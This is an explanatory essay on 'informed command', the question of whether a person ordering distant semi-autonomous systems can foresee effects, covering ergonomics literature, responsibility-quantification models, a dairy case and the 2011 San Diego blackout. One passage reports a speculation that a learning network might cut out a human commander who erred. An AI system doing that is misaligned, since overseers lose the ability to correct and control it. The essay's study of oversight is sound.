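# Informed command: can the person who gives an order to a distant, semi-autonomous system foresee what it will do?

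## What is informed command?

A command is informed when the person giving it can anticipate its likely outcomes and side effects and, if surprised, can change it in time. The idea comes from ergonomics, the study of how people work with machines and with one another. It matters most when a person sends an order to distant machinery that settles some of the details automatically.

Suppose a production planner in Loughborough brings forward an order of artificial hip joints by two days. The planner types the new date into a program, which passes it to scheduling software at the other firms that print, finish and ship the joints. At the printing firm in Poland, the software makes room by postponing another hospital's order. At the finishing plant in Turkey, it adds a night shift under labour rules the planner has never read. No human gave a command after the planner's, yet the planner ordered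 neither change and may never learn of them, because the other firms keep their schedules confidential.

Under the last-command rule, a widely used principle, responsibility lies with the last person to issue the command authorising an activity. This suggests that the planner is responsible for the operations that the other hospital has to put off. The rule seems reasonable when the person can see roughly what will follow, but much less so when they can't. The same difficulty arises for anyone who commands such a system, whether a grid operator, a ship's captain or an army officer.

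### The argument of the 2015 paper

Siemieniuch, Sinclair and Henshaw, three researchers at Loughborough University, described the problem in *Global Drivers, Sustainable Manufacturing and Systems Ergonomics* (*Applied Ergonomics*, 2015). Most of the paper deals with how European manufacturing may have to change by about 2050, as population grows and energy and minerals run short, and with what ergonomists will need to learn as a result. Near the end, the paper lists five ethical issues that arise when people both use and control networks of partly autonomous machinery. One is informed consent to the use of personal data. Another is informed command, which the paper discusses in a single paragraph.

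The argument in that paragraph goes like this:

1. Whoever gives the last command is responsible for the outcomes. The authors offer this as a summary of a UK Ministry of Defence rule, and add that international humanitarian law embodies it too.
2. So whoever gives a command must be able to anticipate its likely outcomes and side effects.
3. This presumes that the person can evaluate those outcomes and, if surprised, can alter the command in time.
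4. With networked devices it is not obvious how anyone could be sure of the outcomes, especially when they occur far away, in a different environment, culture or legal framework.

The paper offers no solution. It says that solutions "are not immediately evident" but that the problem "sits at the heart" of the ergonomics of systems of systems.

This short paragraph cites no document for the military rule or for the claim about humanitarian law, and it extends the rule from the armed forces to factories without saying why it should hold there. It also doesn't show why someone who is responsible must be able to anticipate the effects. Legal systems sometimes hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen, as with the keeper of a dangerous animal, so responsibility without foresight is at least possible. The missing premise is presumably that such responsibility is unfair or does no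 good. The sentence can also be read as a demand on designers, that anyone who intends to hold the commander responsible should build a system whose effects the commander can foresee. That reading probably fits three systems researchers better than a thesis about blame does.

A person can have foresight without the power to correct, or the reverse. A planner who can cancel an order until midnight can manage with a rough forecast, but an engineer who opens a dam's floodgates needs a good one because the water can't be called back. The authors ask for both foresight and the power to correct. The planner in the hip-joint case has neither, and the two failures are connected because the planner would need news of the postponed operations to cancel in time, and no such news arrives.

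The argument is weakest where its wording changes. The paragraph first requires the commander to anticipate the *likely* outcomes, then ends by doubting that anyone could be *sure* of them. A lorry driver who pulls out of a depot isn't sure of the outcome either, yet we readily hold lorry drivers responsible. If informed command required certainty, no command would ever qualify, and the problem would have little to do with networks. The more modest claim, that commanders of such systems often cannot anticipate even the likely outcomes, is more interesting. Whether it is true depends on how these systems behave and how well people understand them. It may well be true, but the paragraph contains no evidence for it.

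### The systems in question

A cyber-physical system is physical machinery that networked computers monitor and control. In an electricity grid with smart meters, for example, the meters measure demand in people's homes, software compares it with supply, and generators and switches respond. Siemieniuch and colleagues take their definition from HYCON2, a European control-engineering project. It describes large physical systems that interact with many distributed computing elements over communication networks, which sometimes restrict the exchange of information. They remark that this is an engineer's description and leaves out the people. A later review, *The identification of knowledge gaps in the technologies of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sinclair, Siemieniuch and Palmer, 2019), uses a definition that includes people, from acatech, the German academy of engineering. Under this definition,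 a cyber-physical system has sensors, actuators, links to other such systems, and dedicated interfaces for human beings.

Much of this machinery is semi-autonomous, meaning it can choose some of its own actions after a command, within limits that people have set. The US National Academies describe three arrangements for unmanned vehicles, which differ in how much the vehicle can choose. Under direct control, an operator steers the vehicle. Under management by consent, the vehicle's software selects an action and waits for the operator's approval. Under management by exemption, the software notifies the operator of the action it has selected and begins to carry it out. *Governance & Autonomy* (2020) gives an example from cars, an overtaking assistant in which the driver decides to pass a slower vehicle while the car's driver-assistance computer holds authority over the manoeuvre.

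Capping autonomy does not solve the problem by itself. Siemieniuch and colleagues report a current view that autonomy should go no higher than level 6 on a scale named after the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 6 the machine allows a person a limited time to veto an action before executing it. They point out that the cap assumes the person with the veto is already informed. A grid operator with thirty seconds to stop a switching operation cannot use the veto well without knowing what the operation will do to the neighbouring region.

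Machines that learn make this harder, and the authors distinguish several kinds of learning with the example of a robot that travels from A to B. A robot that only learns the route is unlikely to cause trouble. One that also searches for faster routes may change its behaviour and its communication links in ways its operators did not expect. The most advanced robot can work out whether the trip is worth making. With learning of this kind, the authors suggest, a network might in extreme cases cut out a human commander who has made mistakes. That last possibility was speculation in 2015, but navigation software was already searching for faster routes and rerouting drivers every day.

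A system of systems is a set of linked systems that together do what none does alone. Each is useful by itself and usually has a different owner. The systems engineer Mark Maier, whose 1998 paper ergonomists in this area regularly cite, gave two tests for telling one from a complicated machine. The first is operational independence, meaning that each component can still do useful work if someone takes the whole apart. The second is managerial independence, meaning that the components actually run separately, under their own managers and for their own purposes. A city's police fleet, ambulance service and traffic lights pass both tests, while a car's gearbox fails both. CPSoS (2016), a European research project on systems of systems, counted electric grids, processing plants, distribution networks and transport as examples.

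Siemieniuch and colleagues use the city to show what happens when several people give commands at once. In an emergency, the traffic system turns the lights green along every route the police cars are taking. An ambulance carrying several very ill people has to cross those routes to reach the hospital, and it is also requesting green lights. The police dispatcher's command was sensible, but its effect on the patients depends on someone else's command and on how the software ranks the two. They concede that the traffic system may have enough spare routes to avoid the worst of this conflict.

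Separate ownership also explains why the commander knows so little. In *Extending systems ergonomics thinking to accommodate the socio-technical issues of Systems of Systems*, Siemieniuch and Sinclair (2014) observe that each owner is responsible for its own system and optimises that. Owners guard their intellectual property and commercial secrets, so there is "seldom sufficient, timely information in circulation" about the whole. They write that surprises are endemic. The 2015 paper explains that no single hierarchy controls the network; each firm runs its own operations, and contracts tie the firms together. A firm may simulate its own plant in detail, but its model has to work with its partners' models, whose workings it probably can't see. A partner may change its system to improve its own performance without knowing what this does elsewhere. This is one source of emergent behaviour,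 which arises from the interaction of the systems and belongs to none of them. The contracts can also affect organisations that never signed them.

More diligence would therefore help the planner in Loughborough only a little. The facts that would have revealed the postponed operations were in another company's computer, and that company had ordinary business reasons not to share them.

### Why this is a problem for ergonomists

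Systems ergonomics is the study and design of work in which people, machines and organisations form one system. Its practitioners design roles by specifying what a person in a given job has to do, what information reaches them, what they have the authority to change, and what they are accountable for.

Siemieniuch and colleagues rely on a set of principles that the social scientist Albert Cherns published in 1976 and revised in 1987. Several apply directly to command. Designers should place responsibility, and authority over resources, as close as possible to the source of any deviation from plan. They should also match the support each role receives to what the role requires, and make sure people get feedback on what they have done. For cyber-physical systems, Siemieniuch and colleagues add that the person in a role should have access to modelling and simulation tools for evaluating the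 consequences of decisions, have the authority to use them, and accept responsibility for the consequences.

By these principles the planner's job is badly designed. The deviation began in Poland, where the planner has no authority. The only feedback is a delivery date, and the available simulation covers one plant out of several. Yet the last-command rule makes the planner fully responsible, without the knowledge needed to discharge that responsibility. The authors never quite say why they place informed command at the center of their subject, but it is very likely because a designer of roles should match responsibility to knowledge and authority, and here the match fails across the whole network, where no single employer can repair it.

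Airline pilots have long faced a milder version of this problem, since they are responsible for the safety of the flight while the autopilot has much of the authority over it. But pilots sit in the aircraft, in front of instruments designed to help them monitor it, and a single airline employs and trains them and maintains the aircraft. The commander of a system of systems may have none of these advantages.

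Researchers disagree somewhat about how well the profession's existing tools can cope. Dogan, Pilfold and Henshaw (2011), in *Ergonomics for Systems of Systems*, judged current methods inadequate for the technical and organisational complexity involved. Sinclair, Siemieniuch and Henshaw (2015), in the conference paper *Job Design for Manufacturing in an Era of Sustainability*, considered some standard techniques, including hierarchical task analysis (breaking a job down into goals and sub-goals), and found it hard to see how anyone could use them to design jobs for networked manufacturing. Both groups drew on the same small circle at Loughborough, which was also arguing for a new research field, so it seems fair to give their judgements somewhat less weight. Davis, Hughes and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful, arguing in *Leveraging socio-technical systems to tackle grand challenges* that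 established socio-technical principles and tools can be applied to new problems such as teams of people and robots. The two positions are closer than they look, because the Loughborough researchers also keep Cherns's principles and object to the methods for applying them when work extends across many organisations.

### Origin and later use of the term

The phrase "informed command" seems to date from 2015, when it appeared in both the journal article and the conference paper on job design. Sinclair and Siemieniuch (2014), in *Ergonomic Issues Arising from the 'Next Manufacturing Revolution'*, had called for an ergonomics of systems of systems but did not mention informed command. The conference version of the paragraph is shorter and moves from the last-command rule to the need to anticipate outcomes. Only the article includes the points that make the problem specific to networks, which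 are altering a command in time and dealing with distant environments, cultures and laws.

The only clear later use of the phrase is in the 2019 review, two of whose three authors had coined it. Sinclair and colleagues went through the published results of 72 European research projects on cyber-physical systems and listed 75 gaps in knowledge. One gap is how to allocate human authority and responsibility, including legal liability, for what such systems do. They found only one project, HoLiDes, that was exploring it, and called this "a little surprising". Their surprise is understandable because, as they note, the physical make-up of such a system may be settled only once it is running and may change at any point afterwards. A commander may therefore not know in advance even which machines will carry out the command.

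The count of one deserves some caution because the reviewers read only the projects' own reports, did no interviews for lack of time, and looked only at Europe. It shows that a particular set of funders had supported little work on the question, but others may have been working on it.

In 2015 the authors treated informed command as a puzzle, but in the 2019 review they used the term for a set of requirements. They argued that because current legal conventions hold people responsible for these systems, those people need education, training, interfaces that show them what is going on, simulation tools, and the means to intervene. They quoted a veteran of 35 years with the Patriot missile system, who concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. They also expected current interfaces to fall short. The review does not specify how much training,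 or how good a simulation, would be enough.

No one outside the Loughborough group appears to have adopted the phrase. The subject has had far more attention under other names, above all "meaningful human control", a prominent term in the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues relate that idea to ability, authority, responsibility and accountability, much the same set of relations that fails in the planner's job. Informed command is narrower. It concerns what one person can foresee when giving an order, and how long they have to take it back.

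## What must a commander know for a command to count as informed?

A commander doesn't need certainty for a command to count as informed, but must know more than its purpose, which even the planner in Loughborough understood. A cheese factory is a useful example for finding the right standard between the two.

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied the control room of a dairy in Israel. When one of its 30 milk containers runs empty, a sensor triggers an alert, and the operator presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month a sensor short-circuits and triggers the alert for a container that still holds milk. If the operator presses the button then, the detergent ruins the milk. The operator can climb up and look inside first, but this takes about 15 minutes and delays production.

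An informed command to flush a container seems to require that the operator know:

- the range of likely outcomes, which are a clean container or, now and then, a container of spoiled milk
- any serious side effects, such as detergent reaching the cheese line
- roughly how probable these are (about 99.975% of alerts are true)
- the conditions in which the system stops being reliable, here a shorted sensor, which the operator might suspect if someone filled the container recently.

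A commander's probability estimates can be very rough. Flushing a full container costs about 5,040 shekels on average, and a needless inspection costs about 750, so inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of a false alert is above about 13%. The actual chance is 0.025%, so an operator could overestimate it five-hundredfold and still give the right command. A reasonable test of an estimate is whether a better one would change the command. Someone who flies a drone over a crowd needs a much finer estimate of the chance of a crash than someone who flies over an empty field. United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower*, an article about software that forecasts conflicts, similarly argues that the aim should be to make uncertainty legible, not to eliminate it.

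Siemieniuch and colleagues wrote that a commander must anticipate "the likely outcomes and side-effects", which leaves it unclear whether "likely" also applies to the side effects. It should not, because a remote chance of killing someone can matter more than a strong chance of delivering a parcel late. But nobody can list every remote possibility. The sensible limit is probably the same as for probabilities, so a commander must anticipate a side effect if knowing about it might change the command.

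The UK Ministry of Defence has adopted a comparable standard for its own staff. The Centre for Military Ethics' *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development* reproduces the ministry's 2022 definition. Depending on their role, staff may need to know a system's purposes, the right environment for it, when not to use it, how well it performs and how it might fail. The definition covers the machine fairly well but doesn't explicitly cover what a command might do to other organisations, which is what the planner was missing.

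Knowing when a system stops being reliable is probably the hardest requirement to meet, because the system may show no sign of it. At the dairy, a false alert looks just like a true one. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report on military AI, performance outside training conditions degrades "unpredictably and without warning". Its example is a targeting algorithm that produces confident but wrong outputs in a new environment. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) adds that performance can also decline over time. A commander therefore needs to learn the system's limits before giving the command, and to know how old that information is.

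### Predictability and understanding

Whether a commander can know these things depends partly on the machine. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the common view that an AI system should do what people expect (predictability) and do it for reasons they can understand (understandability).

Predictability has a technical and an operational sense. A machine is technically predictable if it consistently performs as well in use as it did in testing. It is operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions on a particular job. A rescue drone that finds about 95 of every 100 stranded people in trial after trial has high technical predictability. But when a rescue coordinator sends it over a flooded town, it is operationally unpredictable even if it works perfectly, because nobody knows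 which roofs people have climbed onto and therefore which streets the drone will fly along.

This kind of unpredictability is often harmless, and it may be the reason for using the machine. If the coordinator could list every turn beforehand, an ordinary programmed route would do. The coordinator needs a limit on the drone's possible actions, for example that it will stay inside the town and land when its battery runs low.

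In both senses, predictability is a property of the machine in its setting. The drone may be highly predictable to its makers even if the coordinator has never seen the test results. Foreseeability concerns whether the coordinator could reasonably have anticipated a given outcome, and the law has its own tests for it.

Later work uses "predictability" more broadly. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines its subject as anticipating key indicators, such as performance and safety, across whole AI "ecosystems", and argues that predictability should take priority over performance. That priority makes sense for a commander, because a drone that finds 90 people in 100 and fails only in thick smoke may be safer to command than one that finds 95 and fails for unknown reasons.

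The terms remain unsettled. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, treats predictability, understandability and reliability as dimensions of transparency, and observes that people understand transparency itself in different ways. UNIDIR, announcing Holland Michel's study in *Mystery Machines*, complained that it was unclear how to measure or enforce an appropriate level of predictability or understandability.

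In familiar conditions, a long record can be enough for a commander to predict a machine without understanding it. People take lifts every day without knowing how the controller chooses between floors. Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, argues in a podcast that without sufficient understanding we lose predictability, which seems too strong for such conditions. But a record covers only the conditions in which someone compiled it, so understanding is most valuable where there is no record. The dairy's sensor can wrongly indicate an empty container but not a full one. An engineer can learn this from how the sensor works, whereas someone who only counted faults, at one a month, would need a long time to be confident of it. Understanding may also matter legally, since the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process with an inexplicable outcome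 can count as discriminating.

### The comparison with informed consent

Siemieniuch and colleagues presumably named informed command after informed consent, an idea most fully developed in medicine. According to the Centre for Military Ethics' *What does "informed consent" mean?*, bioethicists require that the patient be capable of making the decision, receive and understand all the relevant information, and agree freely. The relevant information is roughly what a reasonable person would need to know to decide, including how well doctors understand the risks.

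Some of the conditions for informed consent in medicine carry over well to command. A patient can validly consent to a new treatment with unknown effects, provided the doctor explains that there are unknowns and the likely benefits outweigh the risks. Similarly, a commander can perhaps give an informed command to a new machine, provided the commander knows which of its effects nobody has tested. The requirement of understanding also carries over. Doctors often check it by asking patients to repeat the explanation, and an employer could ask a dispatcher to describe what a driverless van will do if the road floods. The level of understanding needed depends on the decision, so a dispatcher may know enough to send the van to a depot but not through a street festival.

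Voluntariness applies less well to command. It matters in medicine because consent exists to protect the person who gives it, and coerced consent doesn't. A commander under pressure from a superior may still know precisely what the machine will do. The pressure may affect how much we blame the commander, but it doesn't make the command less informed.

The comparison fails most seriously because a patient accepts a risk to their own body, while a commander usually imposes one on other people. A minority of bioethicists would let patients waive the right to information and trust the doctor. A dispatcher can't do the equivalent, because the people along the van's route would bear the consequences and they haven't waived anything. The dispatcher also can't use their own appetite for risk to decide how much danger those people should face. A ship's captain who is on board does share the danger,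 but so do the crew and other ships.

The commander may be more like a doctor prescribing a drug than a patient taking it. We expect the doctor to know the drug's usual effect, its dangerous side effects, who should not take it and what to do if something goes wrong. That is close to the list for the dairy operator. Unlike the people along the van's route, though, the patient is asked for consent first.

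### Changing a command in time

Simple arithmetic shows when a commander can still change a command. Suppose a dispatcher is watching a driverless van that is moving at 13 metres per second, about 47 kilometres an hour. Something goes wrong ahead. The dispatcher takes 2 seconds to notice and decide, and the order to stop takes 0.3 seconds to cross the radio link. Before the order arrives, the van travels

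13 × (2 + 0.3) = 29.9 metres.

Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes the van another 17 metres, so it stops about 47 metres from where it was when the trouble appeared. If the video is also 0.3 seconds late, the total rises by about 4 metres. These figures are illustrative, and real delays vary with the person and the link.

The dispatcher can therefore deal with a fallen tree 100 metres ahead, but not with a child who steps out 20 metres ahead. Avoiding the child depends entirely on the van's automatic brakes. A dispatcher who sends the van out without knowing how well those brakes work is giving an uninformed command.

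The same sum applies to slower systems. The time for news to arrive, the commander to notice and decide, the new command to travel and the machine to respond must add up to less than the time until the harm is irreversible. At the dairy, workers usually spot the mistake after about five minutes, when green milk comes down the cheese line. The operator can then stop the flow, but the milk in the container is already lost. For the planner in Loughborough, the news never arrives, so the total is infinite. A veto period shorter than this total is of little use.

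A stop order is also a command, and it can do harm if the van is on a level crossing. The dispatcher needs to know what stopping will do as well as how long it takes.

### Knowing an outcome and determining it

Someone can know what a machine will do without influencing it, as a passenger with a reliable timetable knows when the train will arrive. A person who flips switches at random may also determine what happens without foreseeing it. Informed command requires knowledge of the outcome, but the last-command rule also presupposes that the commander determined it.

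Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much the person determined. They call the result causal responsibility, and distinguish it from both moral responsibility and legal liability. The measure relies on entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain event has an entropy of 0. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

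H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Causal responsibility is then a ratio of two entropies:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

Z is the final action that the person and machine carry out together. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements of its surroundings, Yₐ is its analysis of them, which gives a probability for each possible situation, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The vertical bar means "given", so the top line is the uncertainty that remains about the final action once we know all the machine's variables. In the model, this remainder is the person's contribution. The bottom line, H(Z), is the total uncertainty about the action. The ratio is 0 if the machine's variables determine the action, and 1 if the action is independent of them.

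The formula is simpler when a machine recommends one of two actions and a person makes the final choice. If Y is the recommendation, X is the person's choice and H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two together, then

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X).

Suppose the machine recommends "accept" half the time and "reject" half the time, and the person overrides each kind of recommendation 10% of the time. The person's choices also split evenly, so H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit. The four combinations of advice and choice have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives a joint entropy of about 1.47 bits. The ratio is (1.47 − 1) / 1, or about 0.47, so the person is assigned almost half the responsibility despite following the machine 90% of the time. If the person overrode each kind of recommendation 1% of the time, the ratio would be about 0.08.

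Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, where a person makes the final decision on each engagement. They assumed a rational person who knows the machine's error rates and correctly combines its output with their own information. When person and machine have the same priorities, responsibility depends mainly on which of them is better at telling targets from non-targets. If the machine's sensitivity, a standard measure of this ability, is more than double the person's, the person's responsibility falls below 20%. They concluded that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, which seems right as far as the calculation goes.

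The model requires the probabilities to stay stable, but linked systems often change. It also doesn't account for time. In this application, someone who must approve each engagement and someone who can only veto it get the same score. A dispatcher with two seconds to decide would likewise score the same as one who made identical choices with an hour to decide.

The dairy operator's score is zero. Douer and colleagues estimated that even when the operator suspects a false alert, there is a 99.775% chance that the container is empty. The expected cost of inspecting is then about 748 shekels, compared with about 11 for flushing. A rational operator always flushes, so the alert completely determines the choice. Yet the operator gives the last command and, by the standard above, is fairly well informed.

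The researchers then told five people at the factory about an accident in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. One of the five, a control-room operator, thought the operator in the accident bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor thought that operator was fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, since they asked only one person in each job.

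They suggest the managers were unfair, but the calculated zero may be too generous. In this accident, the shift supervisor had filled the container about half an hour earlier, and a container normally lasts about four hours, so a false alert was much more likely than usual. The operator acted without knowing this, and the supervisor complained that the operator could have called and asked. The dispute is then about whether the command was informed, which a score based on the average alert can't settle.

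### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ran two experiments with students at Tel Aviv University to test whether the model describes real behaviour. Participants acted as quality inspectors. They saw a rectangle whose length was a clue to whether an item was defective, and a red or green light from a classification system, then accepted or rejected the item. Forty percent of the items were defective. Participants gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective item.

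The first experiment had 60 participants. Half saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart ("weak" in the table) and half saw easier ones ("strong"). Everyone worked with a weak system, which classified 69% of items correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87% correctly. They judged 100 items with each, the first 50 mainly for practice. The second experiment had 30 participants, who all saw the hard rectangles and worked with two strong systems. One system had the same priorities as the participants. The other caught nearly every defect but also flagged 65% of the good items.

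The calculated score comes from the model, and the measured score applies the same ratio to participants' choices. For felt responsibility, participants rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participant | System | Calculated | Measured | Felt (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
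| 1 | Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Weak | Strong, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Weak | Strong, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the correlation was 0.98 between calculated and measured responsibility and 0.94 between measured and felt responsibility. Each correlation rests on only six averages, and a correlation can be high even when the predictions are far off. For example, weak participants with a strong system that shared their priorities should have had 12% of the responsibility but took 46% and 43%. Felt responsibility also depended more on how good participants thought the system was than on how much they contributed.

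The weak participants took more responsibility because they relied too much on their own eyes. With the strong system's help they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, but the system alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to follow the system's light every time.

Random overrides also raise the score, which is a problem for using it as a sign of meaningful control, as Douer and Meyer propose. Someone who rolls a ten-sided die and overrides the machine whenever it shows a 1 scores 0.47, the same as the person in the worked example. Someone who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 1, the maximum. Someone who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores 0, because the recommendation completely determines the choice. The calculated version of the score avoids most of these problems by assuming a rational person, but the measured version doesn't.

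Douer and Meyer (2023) offer a partial answer in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. They accept that the original ratio can't be applied to a single past event, and add a score for how reasonable a particular choice was given the information available at the time. The score is e^U for the chosen action divided by e^U for the best available action, where U is an action's expected payoff. The best choice scores 1 and a much worse one scores close to 0.

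In one example, a system flags a case as a signal, meaning one the person should accept. The chance that the signal is real is 72% based on the flag alone, 1% based on the person's own observation alone, and about 8% based on both. Accepting then has an expected payoff of −8.4, and rejecting has one of 7.6. The person rejects, but the signal turns out to be real, and the person loses 20 points. The decision still scores 1 because it was the right one given the evidence. A random override against the evidence would usually score badly.

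The new score changes with the units of the payoffs. If we divide every payoff in the example by 100, the score for accepting rises from almost 0 to about 0.85, although the situation is the same. More importantly, the score takes the person's information as given. The Loughborough planner behaved reasonably on the facts available and would probably score 1, even though the command was far from informed.

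Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, try to account for knowledge in their measure of responsibility. They compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and adjust for how much each party could be expected to know. On this approach, the dairy operator who didn't call the supervisor might bear some responsibility after all. But someone would first have to decide whether an operator who gets many alerts a day, nearly all of them true, should be expected to call.

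## Why can a command to linked systems have effects that nobody predicted?

Suppose an electricity supplier instructs every electric car on its cheap-rate tariff to start charging when the price drops at midnight. Each charger works as instructed, but 50,000 of them switch on together. At 7 kilowatts each, they add 350 megawatts of demand within seconds, roughly the output of a mid-sized power station. This surge is emergent behaviour. It comes from many chargers sharing one price signal and one grid, so inspecting any one charger would not reveal it.

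Emergent behaviour isn't always a surprise. Anyone who knew the number of cars could have predicted this surge by multiplication. Siemieniuch and colleagues point out that emergent behaviour is often intended and useful, and worry only about the kind that is harmful and unexpected. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Emergent failure in infrastructure systems* describes eight real failures of economic infrastructure that arose at least partly from harmful, unexpected emergence. Electricity grids provide the best-documented cases, since investigators can often reconstruct a blackout second by second.

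### The blackout of 8 September 2011

On a hot afternoon in 2011, an 11-minute disturbance cut power to about 2.7 million electricity customers in southern California, Arizona and the Mexican state of Baja California. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reconstructed what happened (FERC and NERC, 2012).

It began when the utility Arizona Public Service sent an experienced technician to do a routine job, isolating some equipment on a 500-kilovolt line that carried power west towards San Diego. A control-room operator read out steps 6 to 16 of a written procedure, and the technician repeated each one back. The technician carried out step 6 but, while busy arranging help for a later step, wrote the completion time beside step 8 and then went straight on to step 9. Step 8 would have given the current another path. Without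 it, the current arced across the switch as the technician cranked it open, and at 15:27:39 protective equipment automatically disconnected the line.

This should have been a minor fault. Operators in North America have to run the grid so that it survives the loss of any single component, a rule known as N-1. The same line had tripped several times before, most recently that July, without causing wider trouble. So the control-room operator had good reason to think that even a botched procedure would disconnect only one line.

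The power the line had been carrying immediately took other routes. Most of it went through a northern link, a group of five lines running from the Los Angeles area to San Diego, where the flow rose by 84%. About 23% went through smaller networks in between, including that of the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in the Californian desert. Equipment there overloaded and disconnected, which pushed still more power onto the northern link. An automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear station would cut San Diego off if the current on that link stayed above 8,000 amps.

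| Time | Event | Current on the northern link afterwards (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The Arizona line trips | 5,900 |
| 15:28:16 | Imperial's two Coachella Valley transformers trip | 6,600 |
| 15:32:10 | Imperial's Ramon transformer trips | about 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | More transformers and a small power plant trip | about 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | A line in Imperial's southern network trips | 8,400 |
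| 15:37:58 | An automatic scheme switches off generators in Mexico | 9,500 |
| 15:38:02 | The same scheme disconnects Imperial from San Diego | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme cuts San Diego off | none |

San Diego, Baja California and the area around Yuma, Arizona, then had far more demand than generation, and within 20 seconds they were dark.

The people in charge were working from mistaken forecasts throughout. Arizona Public Service told the regional coordinator, which had authority over all the operators, that the line would be back within minutes. But the alternating voltages at the two ends of the line had drifted too far out of step to reconnect it safely, and the utility's operators couldn't yet see this on their screens. The coordinator believed the utility and issued no directives during the 11 minutes. The California grid operator saw that the northern link had passed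 its normal limit and thought it had 30 minutes to bring the flow down, but nobody was watching how close the current was to 8,000 amps. The grid operator ordered four generating units in San Diego to start, and none came on in time.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

Each owner had set up its equipment to protect its own part of the grid, and this was part of the trouble. Imperial's relays disconnected the Coachella Valley transformers at 127% of their normal load, not far above their emergency rating of 110%. This made sense for Imperial, since a burnt-out transformer can take months to replace, but it left its operators less than 40 seconds to react. The scheme that switched off the Mexican generators existed to protect a single Imperial transformer. In FERC and NERC's simulation, if the scheme had disconnected only the line to Imperial and left the generators running, the current would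 have settled at about 7,730 amps and San Diego would probably have kept its power. The San Onofre scheme belonged to a third company, Southern California Edison, and had never operated before. Neither Edison nor any of its neighbours had studied how the scheme would affect the wider grid.

A commander who forecasts the effect of an order normally assumes that other owners' machines will keep contributing their share. Under stress, these machines instead responded in ways their owners had chosen years earlier for their own reasons, which made the forecast wrong from then on.

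The operators also lacked information about one another's networks. Neither Imperial nor the Mexican utility could see in real time that the Arizona line was out of service. The California operator could see part of Imperial's network but not the loss of the two transformers. The load on those transformers had exceeded the range of their meters three seconds after the first fault, so even Imperial no longer knew how heavily loaded they were.

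Siemieniuch and colleagues blame gaps like these mainly on commercial confidentiality, and mention security as another reason for withholding data. The 2011 blackout supports the claim that operators know too little about their neighbours, but gives less support to this explanation. FERC and NERC mostly found incomplete models and poor data sharing, and one gap was purely administrative. Planners generally defined the main grid as starting at 100 kilovolts, so they left Imperial's 92-kilovolt local network out of their studies, even though some earlier work had shown that it mattered. Secrecy may matter more between competing manufacturers than between utilities, which share a duty to maintain the power supply.

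The system can also change after someone has studied it. Power on the line between Imperial and San Diego reversed direction more than once during the 11 minutes. Disconnecting that line at 15:28 would probably have taken supply away from San Diego. When the automatic scheme disconnected it ten minutes later, this took load off the northern link. An operator who had correctly predicted the command's effect at 15:28 would have been wrong by 15:38, because the effect would have reversed.

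In the grid, these changes followed from physics and fixed protective settings. Software can also rearrange a cyber-physical system deliberately, for example by moving the Loughborough planner's hip joints to a different printer overnight. The planner's simulation from Monday then no longer matches the network. Siemieniuch and colleagues conclude that people who run such systems would have to check them almost continuously, using models that are updated as the systems change. They don't estimate the cost, which would presumably be high.

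An accurate forecast is of little use if it leaves too little time to act. Engineers call a system tightly coupled when a change in one part quickly affects the others and there is little slack to absorb it. Imperial had foreseen part of the cascade. In its plan for the day, it noted that if both Coachella Valley transformers disconnected, the Ramon transformer would follow, and the remedy was to start some gas turbines. But the turbines needed about 10 minutes, and the Ramon transformer lasted less than four. It lasted that long only because it was set to disconnect at 207% of its normal load. At the 120% Imperial had intended, it would have disconnected almost at once.

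San Diego's own utility could have acted faster by cutting off some of its customers. It estimated that it could have shed about 240 megawatts in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. Since 8,000 amps corresponded to about 3,100 megawatts, this would have lowered the current by roughly 620 amps, from the final reading of 8,700 to about 8,080. That would still have been slightly too high, so the utility would have needed to cut off more customers or get help from elsewhere.

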